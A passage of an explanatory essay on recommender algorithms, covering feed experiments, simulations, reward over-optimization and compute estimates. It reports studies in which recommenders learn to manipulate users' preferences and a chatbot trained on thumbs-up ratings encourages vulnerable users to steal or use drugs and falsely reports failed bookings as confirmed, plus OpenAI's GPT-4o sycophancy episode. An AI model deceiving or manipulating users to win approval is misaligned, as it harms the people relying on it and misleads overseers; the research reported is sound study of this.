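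Some opinions are also easier to move than others. People rarely change parties in seven weeks, but they may not have settled views on a new criminal investigation or a foreign president. The shifts Gauthier and colleagues found were in opinions of this kind, and they found no change in partisanship either. A trial that measured only party loyalty and hostility would have detected no political effect from X's algorithm.

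Finally, the Meta trial only switched the algorithm off. If Facebook's ranking had influenced people mainly through the friends they added and the pages and groups they joined over the years, a chronological feed would have left most of that influence in place. This explanation would also fit experiments, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, in which people stopped using Facebook altogether. Leaving Facebook reduced polarization in 2018, and in 2020 it reduced net votes for Trump, though that result missed the preregistered threshold for significance. But nobody has switched Facebook's algorithm on for people who had never used it, so the explanation remains untested on Facebook. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also differed in their owners, users and amount of political content.

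### Running a trial without the platform

Only the Meta study needed the company's permission. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes partnerships with companies as rare and highly selective, and sets out the alternatives, each of which involves a trade-off.

The simplest method is to use a setting that the platform already offers, as Gauthier and colleagues did. This works on phones as well as computers and tests the company's real algorithm, but the researchers can't choose what to compare the algorithm with, and they have to trust participants to comply. About 85% said they had complied. Only 599 participants ran the extension that recorded their feeds at the end, so there is much less evidence about what people saw than about what they thought.

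A browser extension lets researchers control the ranking, as in the study by Piccardi and colleagues and the Powermeter study of search results. But it can only rearrange posts that the platform has already sent or borrow posts from other participants' feeds, and it works only in a desktop browser. Martin Saveski, one of the researchers, told the science journalist Simon Makin that a version for phone apps is harder to build but that the team is exploring it. Recruitment is also harder. About 5,600 people began the screening for the hostility study and 1,256 finished it. Many dropped out because they had the wrong device or browser.

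Automated accounts avoid the need for volunteers, but they have no opinions to change.

The newest option is an open platform such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build feeds and apps. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) asked participants to use Bluesky normally for eight weeks with a feed that might differ from their usual one. Condom-Tibau and colleagues argue that such trials let independent researchers change a working recommender directly, instead of imitating or overlaying one. The results will apply most directly to Bluesky's users, who may not resemble Facebook's.

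Unexpected platform changes, like the emergency measures of 2020, can also affect independent studies. X could have changed its algorithm during the 2023 experiment without telling anyone.

### What creators learn to post

Like the A/B tests described earlier, these trials mostly miss the ranking's effect on creators. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Clementson (2026) argues that this effect gradually changes the supply of information for everybody. Weak or mixed results on persuasion therefore don't rule out serious harm.

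A trial can miss part of ranking's effect if ranking also changes what people post. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of posts would be angry without ranking, and that a ranked feed shows angry posts at one and a half times their share of all posts. On the first day, 15% of the posts in the ranked feed are angry. Creators notice that anger gets attention, and after a few years 20% of all posts are angry, which raises the ranked feed to 30%. A researcher who then moves some users to a chronological feed finds that 20% of its posts are angry and reports a difference of 10 percentage points. The full effect is 20 points, because only 10% of posts would be angry if ranking had never existed, so the researcher has measured half of it. The researcher treats the users with chronological feeds as unaffected by ranking, although the share of angry posts they see is twice what it would otherwise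 have been.

Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their audit may understate the long-term effect for this reason. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed showed posts by political activists 27% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts by news organizations 58% less often. The ranked feed therefore rewards some kinds of account with more exposure, which may influence what kind people choose to run.

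It is harder to show that creators respond and to measure how much. The short videos on TikTok and the toenail fungus in ads are suggestive examples. Wang Yuxin (2026), in *什么内容被放大，是平台价值导向的直接投射*, a commentary in the Chinese Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*, describes accounts that tried to set people from different regions against each other by inventing a story about shoppers stealing cooked food from Sam's Club stores. Wang blames algorithms that favour interactions and completed views, and adds that AI tools have made such stories easy to produce. The commentary calls for stricter supervision of platforms and doesn't measure how much the ranking contributed. Some of these posts would exist without it, since newspapers used scandal to sell copies long before ranked feeds existed.

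There is also evidence that any harm is too small to show up in what users believe. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) followed two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the COVID-19 pandemic, and tracked their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is weaker evidence against the supply argument than against the idea that using these platforms misinforms people, because a false story that starts on a platform can spread through television, friends or politicians to people who rarely use the platform, and comparing heavier and lighter use would miss that.

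A better test would randomize creators instead of readers. A platform could stop giving extra reach to angry posts by a random group of creators and see whether those creators write fewer of them. It could also change the ranking for whole countries or language communities, as eBay did when it switched off its ads in whole media markets, so that most creators and their audiences would have the same ranking. Outsiders would struggle to run either experiment. Even on Bluesky, an experimental feed with a few thousand readers gives a creator with a million followers no reason to write differently.

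## Simulations and training experiments: changing the user and over-optimizing the measure

Experiments on feeds can show that a ranking changes people, but they can't easily show whether those changes get the system more clicks, or whether training would lead the system to cause them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that training would. He wrote that the way to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like, because a predictable person will click on whatever the system expects. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing…*, called this a bold and surprising claim and asked what supports it.

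Most of the support comes from simulations. A simulation can show that an algorithm would learn to change its users if they responded in a certain way, but it doesn't establish that real people respond that way.

### Why the horizon matters

Suppose someone clicks on 30% of science videos and 20% of conspiracy videos. Each conspiracy video that the feed shows raises the second figure by 5 percentage points, up to 60%. Here are the expected clicks from two strategies:

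| Number of recommendations | Only science | Only conspiracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 10.2 |

A ranker that scores each video separately will always show science videos. A system that maximizes total clicks over 20 recommendations will show conspiracy videos from the start, even though they get fewer clicks at first. A system's horizon is the stretch of future that counts toward its reward, and researchers call a system myopic if only the next response counts. The usual way to train a system with a long horizon is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards that may arrive much later.

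A myopic ranker gains nothing by changing people, but it can still change them as a side effect. If this person had started by clicking on 31% of conspiracy videos, the myopic ranker would have shown only conspiracy videos, and the click rate on them would still have risen to 60%. A long horizon matters because it can make a system give up clicks now in order to change someone.

Making users more predictable directly benefits a system only if it is graded on the accuracy of its predictions, as in performative risk. A system that maximizes clicks benefits only if the more predictable users also click more, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but contributes no clicks.

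### An outer loop can supply the incentive

If long horizons are the problem, an obvious remedy is to keep the recommender myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that this is harder than it sounds. They built a small game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
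|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A myopic agent should therefore defect every time, and the agents did so with ordinary training.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many copies at once and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that had happened to cooperate were in a better position when the agents were compared, so they were copied more often. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although the reward was the same and every agent still ignored the future.

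Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although it too ignored future rewards. It seldom switched actions, so most of its rewards came from cooperating after cooperating (0 points) or defecting after defecting (−0.5 points), which made cooperating look about as good as defecting.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where recommenders predict which article a user will click on. Putting an article at the top always raises that type of user's interest in its topic, and how often users visit depends on how much the top article interests them. These effects occur with any recommender, but population-based training made them stronger. Accuracy rose faster, users' interests shifted further, and the mix of users changed sooner, typically until only one type remained. Among recommenders with less than 60% accuracy,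 population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so only the better predictors seem to have benefited from changing their users.

One remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any change it makes. This nearly eliminated cooperation in the game, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well on the news site.

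YouTube's outer loop is a slower selection process of the same general kind. Moving viewers between A/B test groups every day would work like context swapping, but the tests could then no longer measure slow effects the company cares about, such as retention.

### Two recommenders that learned to change people

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents each simulated user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Items also have directions, and users get more value from items that point the same way as their preferences. All users' preferences start near 130 degrees, and users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users whose preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving users' preferences there.

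The next table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged first by their preferences at the time and then by two other standards.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

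The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by pushing users toward one region of the circle. These users' eventual choices had no value under their initial preferences. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less.

The last row shows the remedy, which works like a trust region. Nobody can list every harmful way to change a person, so Carroll and colleagues choose two outcomes that seem safe and penalize the system for straying from them. In one, the user keeps their initial preferences, and in the other, those preferences develop as they would with random recommendations. The system's reward then weights all three columns equally.

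The loss of engagement is 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight. A platform that adopted a long horizon to raise engagement and then added this penalty would end up 8% below the myopic system it started with. The penalty also discourages good changes, such as coming to love opera because a feed kept suggesting it.

The method doesn't need to observe preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues trained a user model on 7,500 records of what the simulated users had seen and chosen, then trained a penalized recommender on that model. This recommender did almost as well as one trained directly on the simulated users. However, the researchers had to supply the rule that turns preferences into choices, which nobody knows exactly for real people.

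In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender to pick 30 political articles in a row for one of five simulated users. The articles came from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side made such users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%.

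With left-wing users, the recommender spent about the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. It spent the second half showing left-wing articles to these users, who were now more partisan. With right-wing users it did the reverse, and it didn't try to polarize the centrist. It followed the same pattern with four users it hadn't encountered in training.

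A much simpler recommender earned about as many clicks. It chose at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the source that had the highest click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept converging on the manipulative strategy when a largely harmless one was nearly as good. The comparison also suggests that manipulation earned few extra clicks, although the simple recommender polarized users slightly too, by showing some opposing articles at random. Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately used a form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best strategy, so it would eventually find even a tiny advantage. Large commercial systems have no such guarantee and might miss an advantage that small.

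### The assumptions behind the results

In all three simulations, the researchers decided in advance how recommendations would change users.

| Simulation | How users change | What the recommender gains |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Interest grows in whatever the feed shows, and uninterested users visit less | More accurate predictions |
| Carroll and colleagues | Preferences drift toward what the feed offers, and choices are less random in two places | More engagement |
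| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Opposing articles make users more partisan | More clicks on articles from the user's own side |

Krueger et al. and Carroll et al. acknowledge that they built the incentive into their simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their assumption on research in which seeing opposing views on social media made people more polarized. If articles with opposing views made people more moderate instead, the recommender's strategy would backfire.

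The simulated users also change very fast, over thirty recommendations, or a few minutes of TikTok. By contrast, Gauthier and colleagues had people use X's ranked feed for about seven weeks and found only modest shifts in opinion and none in partisanship. A system would probably need a horizon of weeks or months to benefit from changes that slow.

Deployed rankers mostly seem to have shorter horizons than that. Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders as traditionally myopic, and X's ranker still predicts reactions to one post at a time. But in 2022 they reported a growing trend of training for long-term engagement, with published work from YouTube and Meta. Some platforms choose the weights in their scoring formulas to improve retention, which adds a longer-horizon outer loop to a myopic ranker. It is less clear how long the horizons of the deployed reinforcement learning systems are.

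There is also little sign that people have become predictable. After years of optimized feeds, users of most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts. Franklin (2022) suggested in workshop slides that recommenders make people more alike and more predictable by showing them a narrow selection, without planning to. In Netflix's holdback, however, two months of improvements led people to watch a wider range of titles. Neither the low engagement nor the Netflix result rules out Russell's mechanism, since people might have been even less predictable without the feeds. A direct test would measure how well the same model predicts people who have spent months on different feeds.

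### How far ahead a user has to look

Users can change the recommender too, by refusing things they don't want to see more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how patient they have to be for this to work. In the paper's model, a user's deliberate side decides whether to start an item, and their impulsive side decides how long to continue. The algorithm maximizes the total time the user spends on items.

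One of Shirali's examples is someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Once the singer comes on, this person listens for a long time, so the algorithm keeps recommending the singer. Refusing would correct it, but at the price of some silence now. Refusing pays only if:

user's horizon > value of calm music ÷ (value of calm music − value of the singer)

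If calm music is worth 10 to the user and the singer 8, a user who refuses the singer loses 8 once and gains 2 on every later recommendation. Four later recommendations make up the loss, so the user needs a horizon of more than five recommendations, counting the current one, to come out ahead. Users with shorter horizons accept the singer and end up serving the algorithm's objective. The threshold matters when most other users like the tempting option, because the algorithm then recommends it by default.

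The threshold rises to 20 if the singer is worth 9.5 and falls to 1.25 if the singer is worth 2. The model therefore implies that people get stuck with things slightly worse than what they want, while almost anyone would refuse something much worse. But it assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, which may not be true of someone who scrolls until 2 a.m.

A button for expressing disinterest makes the task easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. Suppose pressing it carries a penalty of 1 and the singer holds the user's attention twice as long as calm music does. The threshold then falls from 5 to 3.5, because the user can send a clear signal and still listen to the singer some of the time.

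### When a higher score means a worse result

Even if users never change, optimizing a proxy objective harder can eventually make the true result worse. The clearest measurements of this effect come from language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimize another model's answers to score highly on the reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far over-optimization can go. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They used this model to label training data for smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized answers for the proxies' scores.

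The proxy score kept rising as the answers moved further from the original model's, but the true score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-*n*, the true score followed this curve:

true score = *d* × (α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence

α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of 1 and 0.25, the results are:

| Answers to choose from (approximate) | KL divergence (nats) | True score |
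|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 |

The gain falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, whatever the values of the coefficients. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the term β*d* becomes β log *d*.

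Gao and colleagues think the true score falls because the optimized answers no longer resemble those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length after the extra text has become padding. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, some answers would be selected because noise had raised their proxy scores, so the true score would rise more slowly, but it would never fall.

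Larger proxies and more data gave higher true scores. Increasing the optimized model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the true score peaked. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar gain, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. The same warning applies to comparing recommenders trained in different ways.

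These models date from the time of GPT-3, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Several groups, including Audrey Huang and co-workers (2025), have reduced the problem by making the optimizer more cautious about uncertain scores.

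Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of preference data allows a developer to go. Their result is roughly:

best achievable gain ∝ √min(log *M*, *K*)

*M* is the number of comparisons in the data, and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. The analysis assumes that the true scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. A KL divergence of *K* nats allows about as much selection as picking the best of e<sup>*K*</sup> answers, and the expected highest score among *n* answers grows only with the square root of log *n*. The data impose a similar limit, because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and provide no information about the rest.

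In their experiments, a model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 judgments, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula fitted the peak true scores with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, though, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. If the peak were exactly proportional to √log *M*, 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) would raise it by only 40%.

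A recommender has billions of clicks to learn from but far less data on whether people were glad they clicked. If the same logic applies, the smaller dataset limits how hard a platform can usefully optimize. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, users disliked the political tweets that Twitter's ranking picked. This may be a sign that the ranking was over-optimized, but comparing two timelines can't show where further optimization starts to make results worse.

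### Training on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how a language model behaves when trained on an objective as simple as a thumbs-up. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

The chatbot's behaviour changed within a few rounds. It encouraged simulated therapy clients to use drugs or steal if they seemed to want encouragement. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told customers that their bookings had gone through, since they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

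In the first therapy tests, every client rewarded bad advice, which is unrealistic. In a later test, only 2% of clients were vulnerable in this way. The chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them. This would look like an improvement in an A/B test that compared average ratings. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity found no difference from the original model.

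Attempts to fix the problem sometimes made it harder to notice. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. Another method had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but began to talk customers out of booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

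None of this required a long horizon. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and training over up to ten turns was too unstable to add much harm. Keeping a system myopic therefore gives little protection if one message can change what a person thinks before they rate it.

Williams and colleagues didn't test their chatbots on people, but OpenAI inadvertently did something similar with real users when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it did well in A/B tests. OpenAI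 withdrew the update after users complained.

The incident is weaker evidence about causes than the simulations are, because OpenAI made several changes at once and said only that each may have contributed. But it shows that real users' ratings didn't expose the problem before release. The people in the A/B test gave the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model, so their approval wasn't an independent check.

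Many recommenders also use thumbs-up ratings without producing anything like this. A ranker can flatter someone only if a suitable video already exists, while a language model can write the flattery and adapt it to a lonely or gullible person after reading a few lines. The same simple objective can therefore be much more dangerous in a system that has more actions to choose from and better understands the person it's talking to. Gao and colleagues found that a larger model didn't over-optimize more, but they compared only two sizes and considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy.

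In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should discourage flattery that people later regret, but it also rewards the model for effects over a longer period, so a model could earn a higher reward by gradually making people easier to satisfy.

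## Compute, data and reach as proxies

Most outsiders can't run experiments on a platform, but they can sometimes estimate how much computation went into its ranker, how much data the ranker learned from and how many people use the platform. Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation. Developers of language models have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as its training compute grows, a pattern called a scaling law. If recommenders follow a similar law, outsiders might be able to infer something about their optimization power from their size.

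### A scaling law for recommenders

For years, recommenders didn't seem to follow a scaling law. Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) reported in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* that Meta's older models stopped improving beyond a certain size. The model they built to replace them treats a user's history as a sequence of items and reactions, and predicts the next reaction much as a language model predicts the next word. Its error kept falling as they increased training compute about a thousandfold.

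They measured error as normalized entropy (NE), which is the model's average log loss divided by the loss from predicting the same average rate for everyone. An NE of 1 means that the model is no better than the average, and 0 means perfect prediction. For ranking, they fitted this curve:

NE = 0.549 − 0.0053 × ln *C*

*C* is the training compute per day, in petaFLOPs (10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs). They also give a rule of thumb that cutting NE by 0.001 generally improves the platform's main metrics by 0.5%. Together, these give the value of a tenfold increase in compute:

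1. ln *C* rises by 2.303.
2. NE falls by 0.0053 × 2.303 = 0.0122.
3. The main metrics improve by 12.2 × 0.5%, or about 6%.

The same paper reports an A/B test of the new ranker against the old one, so we can check the rule of thumb.

| Outcome | Fall in NE | Improvement by the rule | Measured improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main engagement event | 0.0137 | 6.9% | 12.4% |
| Main consumption event | 0.0197 | 9.9% | 4.4% |

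The rule's predictions were too low by nearly half for one outcome and more than twice too high for the other. A cruder calculation starts from the new ranker's computational complexity, which is 285 times that of the old one, or about 2.45 tenfold increases. Dividing 12.4% by 2.45 gives about 5% per tenfold increase, but this attributes the new design's entire gain to compute.

More recent figures from Meta's ad system are lower. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a large model that summarizes a person's history as 2,048 numbers, which a smaller ranker uses to choose an ad. A tenfold increase in the large model's compute reduces its NE by 0.10–0.12%, and about half of that gain carries over to the ranker. In A/B tests, a 0.25% reduction in the ranker's NE came with 4.3% more conversions. If conversions rise in proportion to the reduction in NE, each tenfold increase in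 compute yields about 1% more conversions.

The two estimates can differ sixfold without contradicting each other because they cover different objectives and different parts of the system. But the gap shows that there is no general way to convert compute into effect, even within one company. Both estimates also imply steeply diminishing returns. At 6% per step, doubling engagement would take about 500 billion times as much compute, if the trend held that far.

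### Recent models and their gains

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, has deployed some of the largest rankers with published sizes. *TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model scaled to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on live traffic and 15 billion offline, up from about 1 billion in the previous design. *TransX Technical Report* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a LinkedIn model that uses about five times the FLOPs per request of an earlier one at the same serving cost. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with over 400 million daily users, has published a series of tests, including *UniFormer* (2026) on a new ranker and *PSG* (2026) on the re-ranking step.

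| Source | Platform | Change in A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | ByteDance | Orders +1.7%, live-streaming revenue +1.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | LinkedIn | Click-through rate +6.0%, conversions +4.5% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Facebook ads | Conversions +4.3% |
| *UniFormer* | Kuaishou | Time in the app +0.10% (main app) and +0.26% (Lite version) |
| *PSG* | Kuaishou | Time in the app +0.18% |

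Meta's *From user sequences to scaling laws* (2026) credits the company's sequence models and related changes with raising conversions by a cumulative 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook, where ad clicks also rose by 3.5%.

Advertising and shopping metrics rise by one percent or more, while time in the app rises by tenths of a percent. People who already spend two hours a day on Kuaishou have little time to add. Conversions are rarer, and some of the extra ones may be purchases that people would have made anyway, as with the shoe shop's reminder. A 4% gain in conversions therefore doesn't necessarily affect people more than a 0.2% gain in viewing time.

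Companies are also more likely to publish successes, and some accept weak evidence of success. In *CC-RankMixer* (2026), a new music recommender raised listening time per user by 7.4% over five days, with a p-value of 0.16. The company's threshold for launching was 0.20, and it stopped the test when the results met its launch criterion. At that threshold, a model with no effect has a one in ten chance of a favourable result with a single check, and a higher chance with repeated checks.

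### Comparison with language models

Parameter counts are a poor basis for comparing recommenders with language models. The largest of Meta's 2024 recommenders had 1.5 trillion parameters, but nearly all of them were in lookup tables with a row of numbers for each item or other entity. Each prediction uses only a tiny fraction of the rows.

Training compute is a better basis. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) calculates it as the number of trained parameters times the number of data points times a constant, usually 6 for language models. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens (pieces of text), which gives about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (FLOPs). Zhai and colleagues put the compute for a year's training of their largest recommender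 close to that figure.

The models that Xiong and colleagues used to study scaling were much smaller. Training on 30 billion examples at about 12 billion FLOPs each takes 3.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs, or roughly 10<sup>21</sup> if the 12 billion includes only the computation for making predictions, not for learning from them.

Meta's main advertising model, GEM, may be far larger. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM scale* (2026) reports that GEM trains on several thousand of the latest GPUs, uses 20–25% of their theoretical capacity and quadrupled its training FLOPs in 12 months. If "several thousand" means 4,000 and each GPU can do 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the cluster running at 22.5% of capacity would take two days to match the compute used to train GPT-3, and would reach 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs if it ran for a year.

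GEM's estimated training compute is not far below that of current frontier models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs to train. So it isn't clear that the largest recommenders use much less training compute than general models, although the estimate for GEM could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

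Outsiders have made errors of this kind about language models too. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that people had generally overestimated how much compute Claude required, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one commenter had put the original training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, then halved the estimate of the hardware involved. Many people try to estimate the compute behind Claude, but far fewer do so for a ranker, which has no public price per use to work backwards from.

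### More effect from less compute

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as needing less training compute to reach the same capability because of better algorithms or data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for language models falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, reaching a given capability takes about 1/36 of the compute it took two years ago, so a compute figure from then understates what the same amount of compute can achieve now.

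Rankers have had similar efficiency gains. In *HeMix* (2026), a new design with 101 million parameters predicted clicks as accurately as an earlier one with 850 million and used about an eighth of the compute. An outsider who knew only the compute would have thought the new model was much weaker.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limiting AI development. Pretraining loss is a language model's error in predicting text, before reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that, in the data Kaplan released, three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Prediction error has the same weakness for recommenders, as the mismatch between NE and the A/B results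 at Meta illustrates.

A ranker can have a large effect even if it uses little compute, so a regulator can't conclude from a low compute figure that it has little influence. In the model of Netflix users, matrix factorization, which takes very little compute by current standards, accounted for 12 of the 16 percentage points that separate today's recommender from random titles. Scaling laws describe small further improvements to a system that already works, so they leave out the largest part of its effect, which came from having any reasonable recommender at all.

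### Which compute to count

The deployed ranker may account for only a small part of the compute that shapes its choices. Meta's large model of user histories does more than 45 times as much sequence processing as the ranker that uses its summaries. Another Meta model, GEM, transfers what it has learned to all of the company's ad models, according to Meta (2025). Any one of those ad models would look modest if examined alone, and its training compute wouldn't include GEM's.

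Using a ranker can also take more compute than training it. LinkedIn's system handles about 20,000 requests a second, each with roughly 500 to 1,200 candidates, so it computes between 0.9 and 2.1 trillion scores a day. If each score took a billion FLOPs, a year of serving would take about 1 to 2.5 times as much compute as training GPT-3. Serving compute grows with the number of users and the number of candidates, so it reflects reach as well as selection strength.

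Serving cost is an unreliable measure of either. Xu and colleagues cut it by almost 80% by processing people's histories before requests arrived and storing the results, a change users would not have noticed.

Training compute is hard to define for a system that is continually retrained. A language model has a main training run with a beginning and an end, but a recommender learns from new clicks every day. Meta's largest test model would count as about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs over one day and more than 10<sup>23</sup> over a year. A year is an arbitrary choice, and much of last year's training may no longer matter because the videos and people's interests have changed. A small daily update adapts the ranker to people's current interests, so it may increase clicks more than a much larger amount of training on old data.

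### Limited actions and users who can leave

Training compute can also make a video recommender look more powerful than it is. More compute often lets a language model do new things, such as write a working program, but a recommender still chooses from the same videos. Better predictions help only where it was choosing the wrong videos, and much of what people click on is unpredictable.

Keeping people on an app longer is evidently easier than bringing them back. In *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026), a new system for Kuaishou's Brazilian app raised usage time by 0.37% but raised the number of users still using it a week later by only 0.19%. *FlashEvaluator* (2026) found a proportionally larger gap in China, where time per user rose by 0.14% and a seven-day retention measure rose by 0.04%.

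These tests lasted about a week, so if a more aggressive ranker tired people out and they left two months later, the tests would have recorded only the initial gain. FLOP counts don't measure this delayed loss or how much competition the platform faces.

### The amount of data

Zhai and colleagues estimated that the largest platforms process orders of magnitude more user actions in a day than the number of tokens GPT-3 was trained on. But the type of data matters as much as the amount. Xiong and colleagues gave a model 1,000 past events per user in different mixtures, and an even split between ad views and conversions worked best. With views alone, normalized entropy (NE) was 0.15% higher, a larger loss than cutting the model's compute to a tenth would cause. Conversions alone were also worse, because they are so rare that the last 1,000 included very old ones.

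Data volume mostly indicates how accurately a system could predict, so it is a proxy for how well the system can select items that serve its objective. It is also partly a result of the system's success, since people who watch more generate more records. A few records of items shown at random may be more useful for learning what the ranker causes than all the other records.

### Users and decisions

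The number of users is the easiest quantity to find, because companies often announce it. Performative power is an average over people, so doubling the user base leaves it unchanged but doubles the total effect. Kuaishou's 0.18% gain in viewing time is only 13 seconds per person per day, but across 400 million people it comes to 1.4 million hours a day.

A system can have many users without influencing them. A phone's clock app might have a billion users, but it makes no choices for them. A social network may have kept its users because their friends are there, not because of its ranker. However, a small number of users rules out a large total effect on the population, unless those users are unusually influential. It is therefore reasonable to use reach, rather than compute, to decide which systems to examine first, because a ranker with a billion users could matter far more than one that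 uses more compute but has only a million.

The number of decisions per day is closer to a measure of total selection. Kuaishou's re-ranker builds an ordered list of six videos from 60 candidates. There are 36 billion possible lists, so finding the best one every time would amount to 35 bits of selection per list. But the number of decisions depends on how engineers divide up the work. If the app requested one video at a time instead of six, it would make six times as many decisions, and people might see the same videos. As with bits added up over a population, we can tell little from the total about whether any one decision made a difference.

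None of these counts measures a realized effect. Multiplying the number of users by the effect per person would give the total effect, but the effect per person has to be measured in an experiment.

### Language models inside rankers

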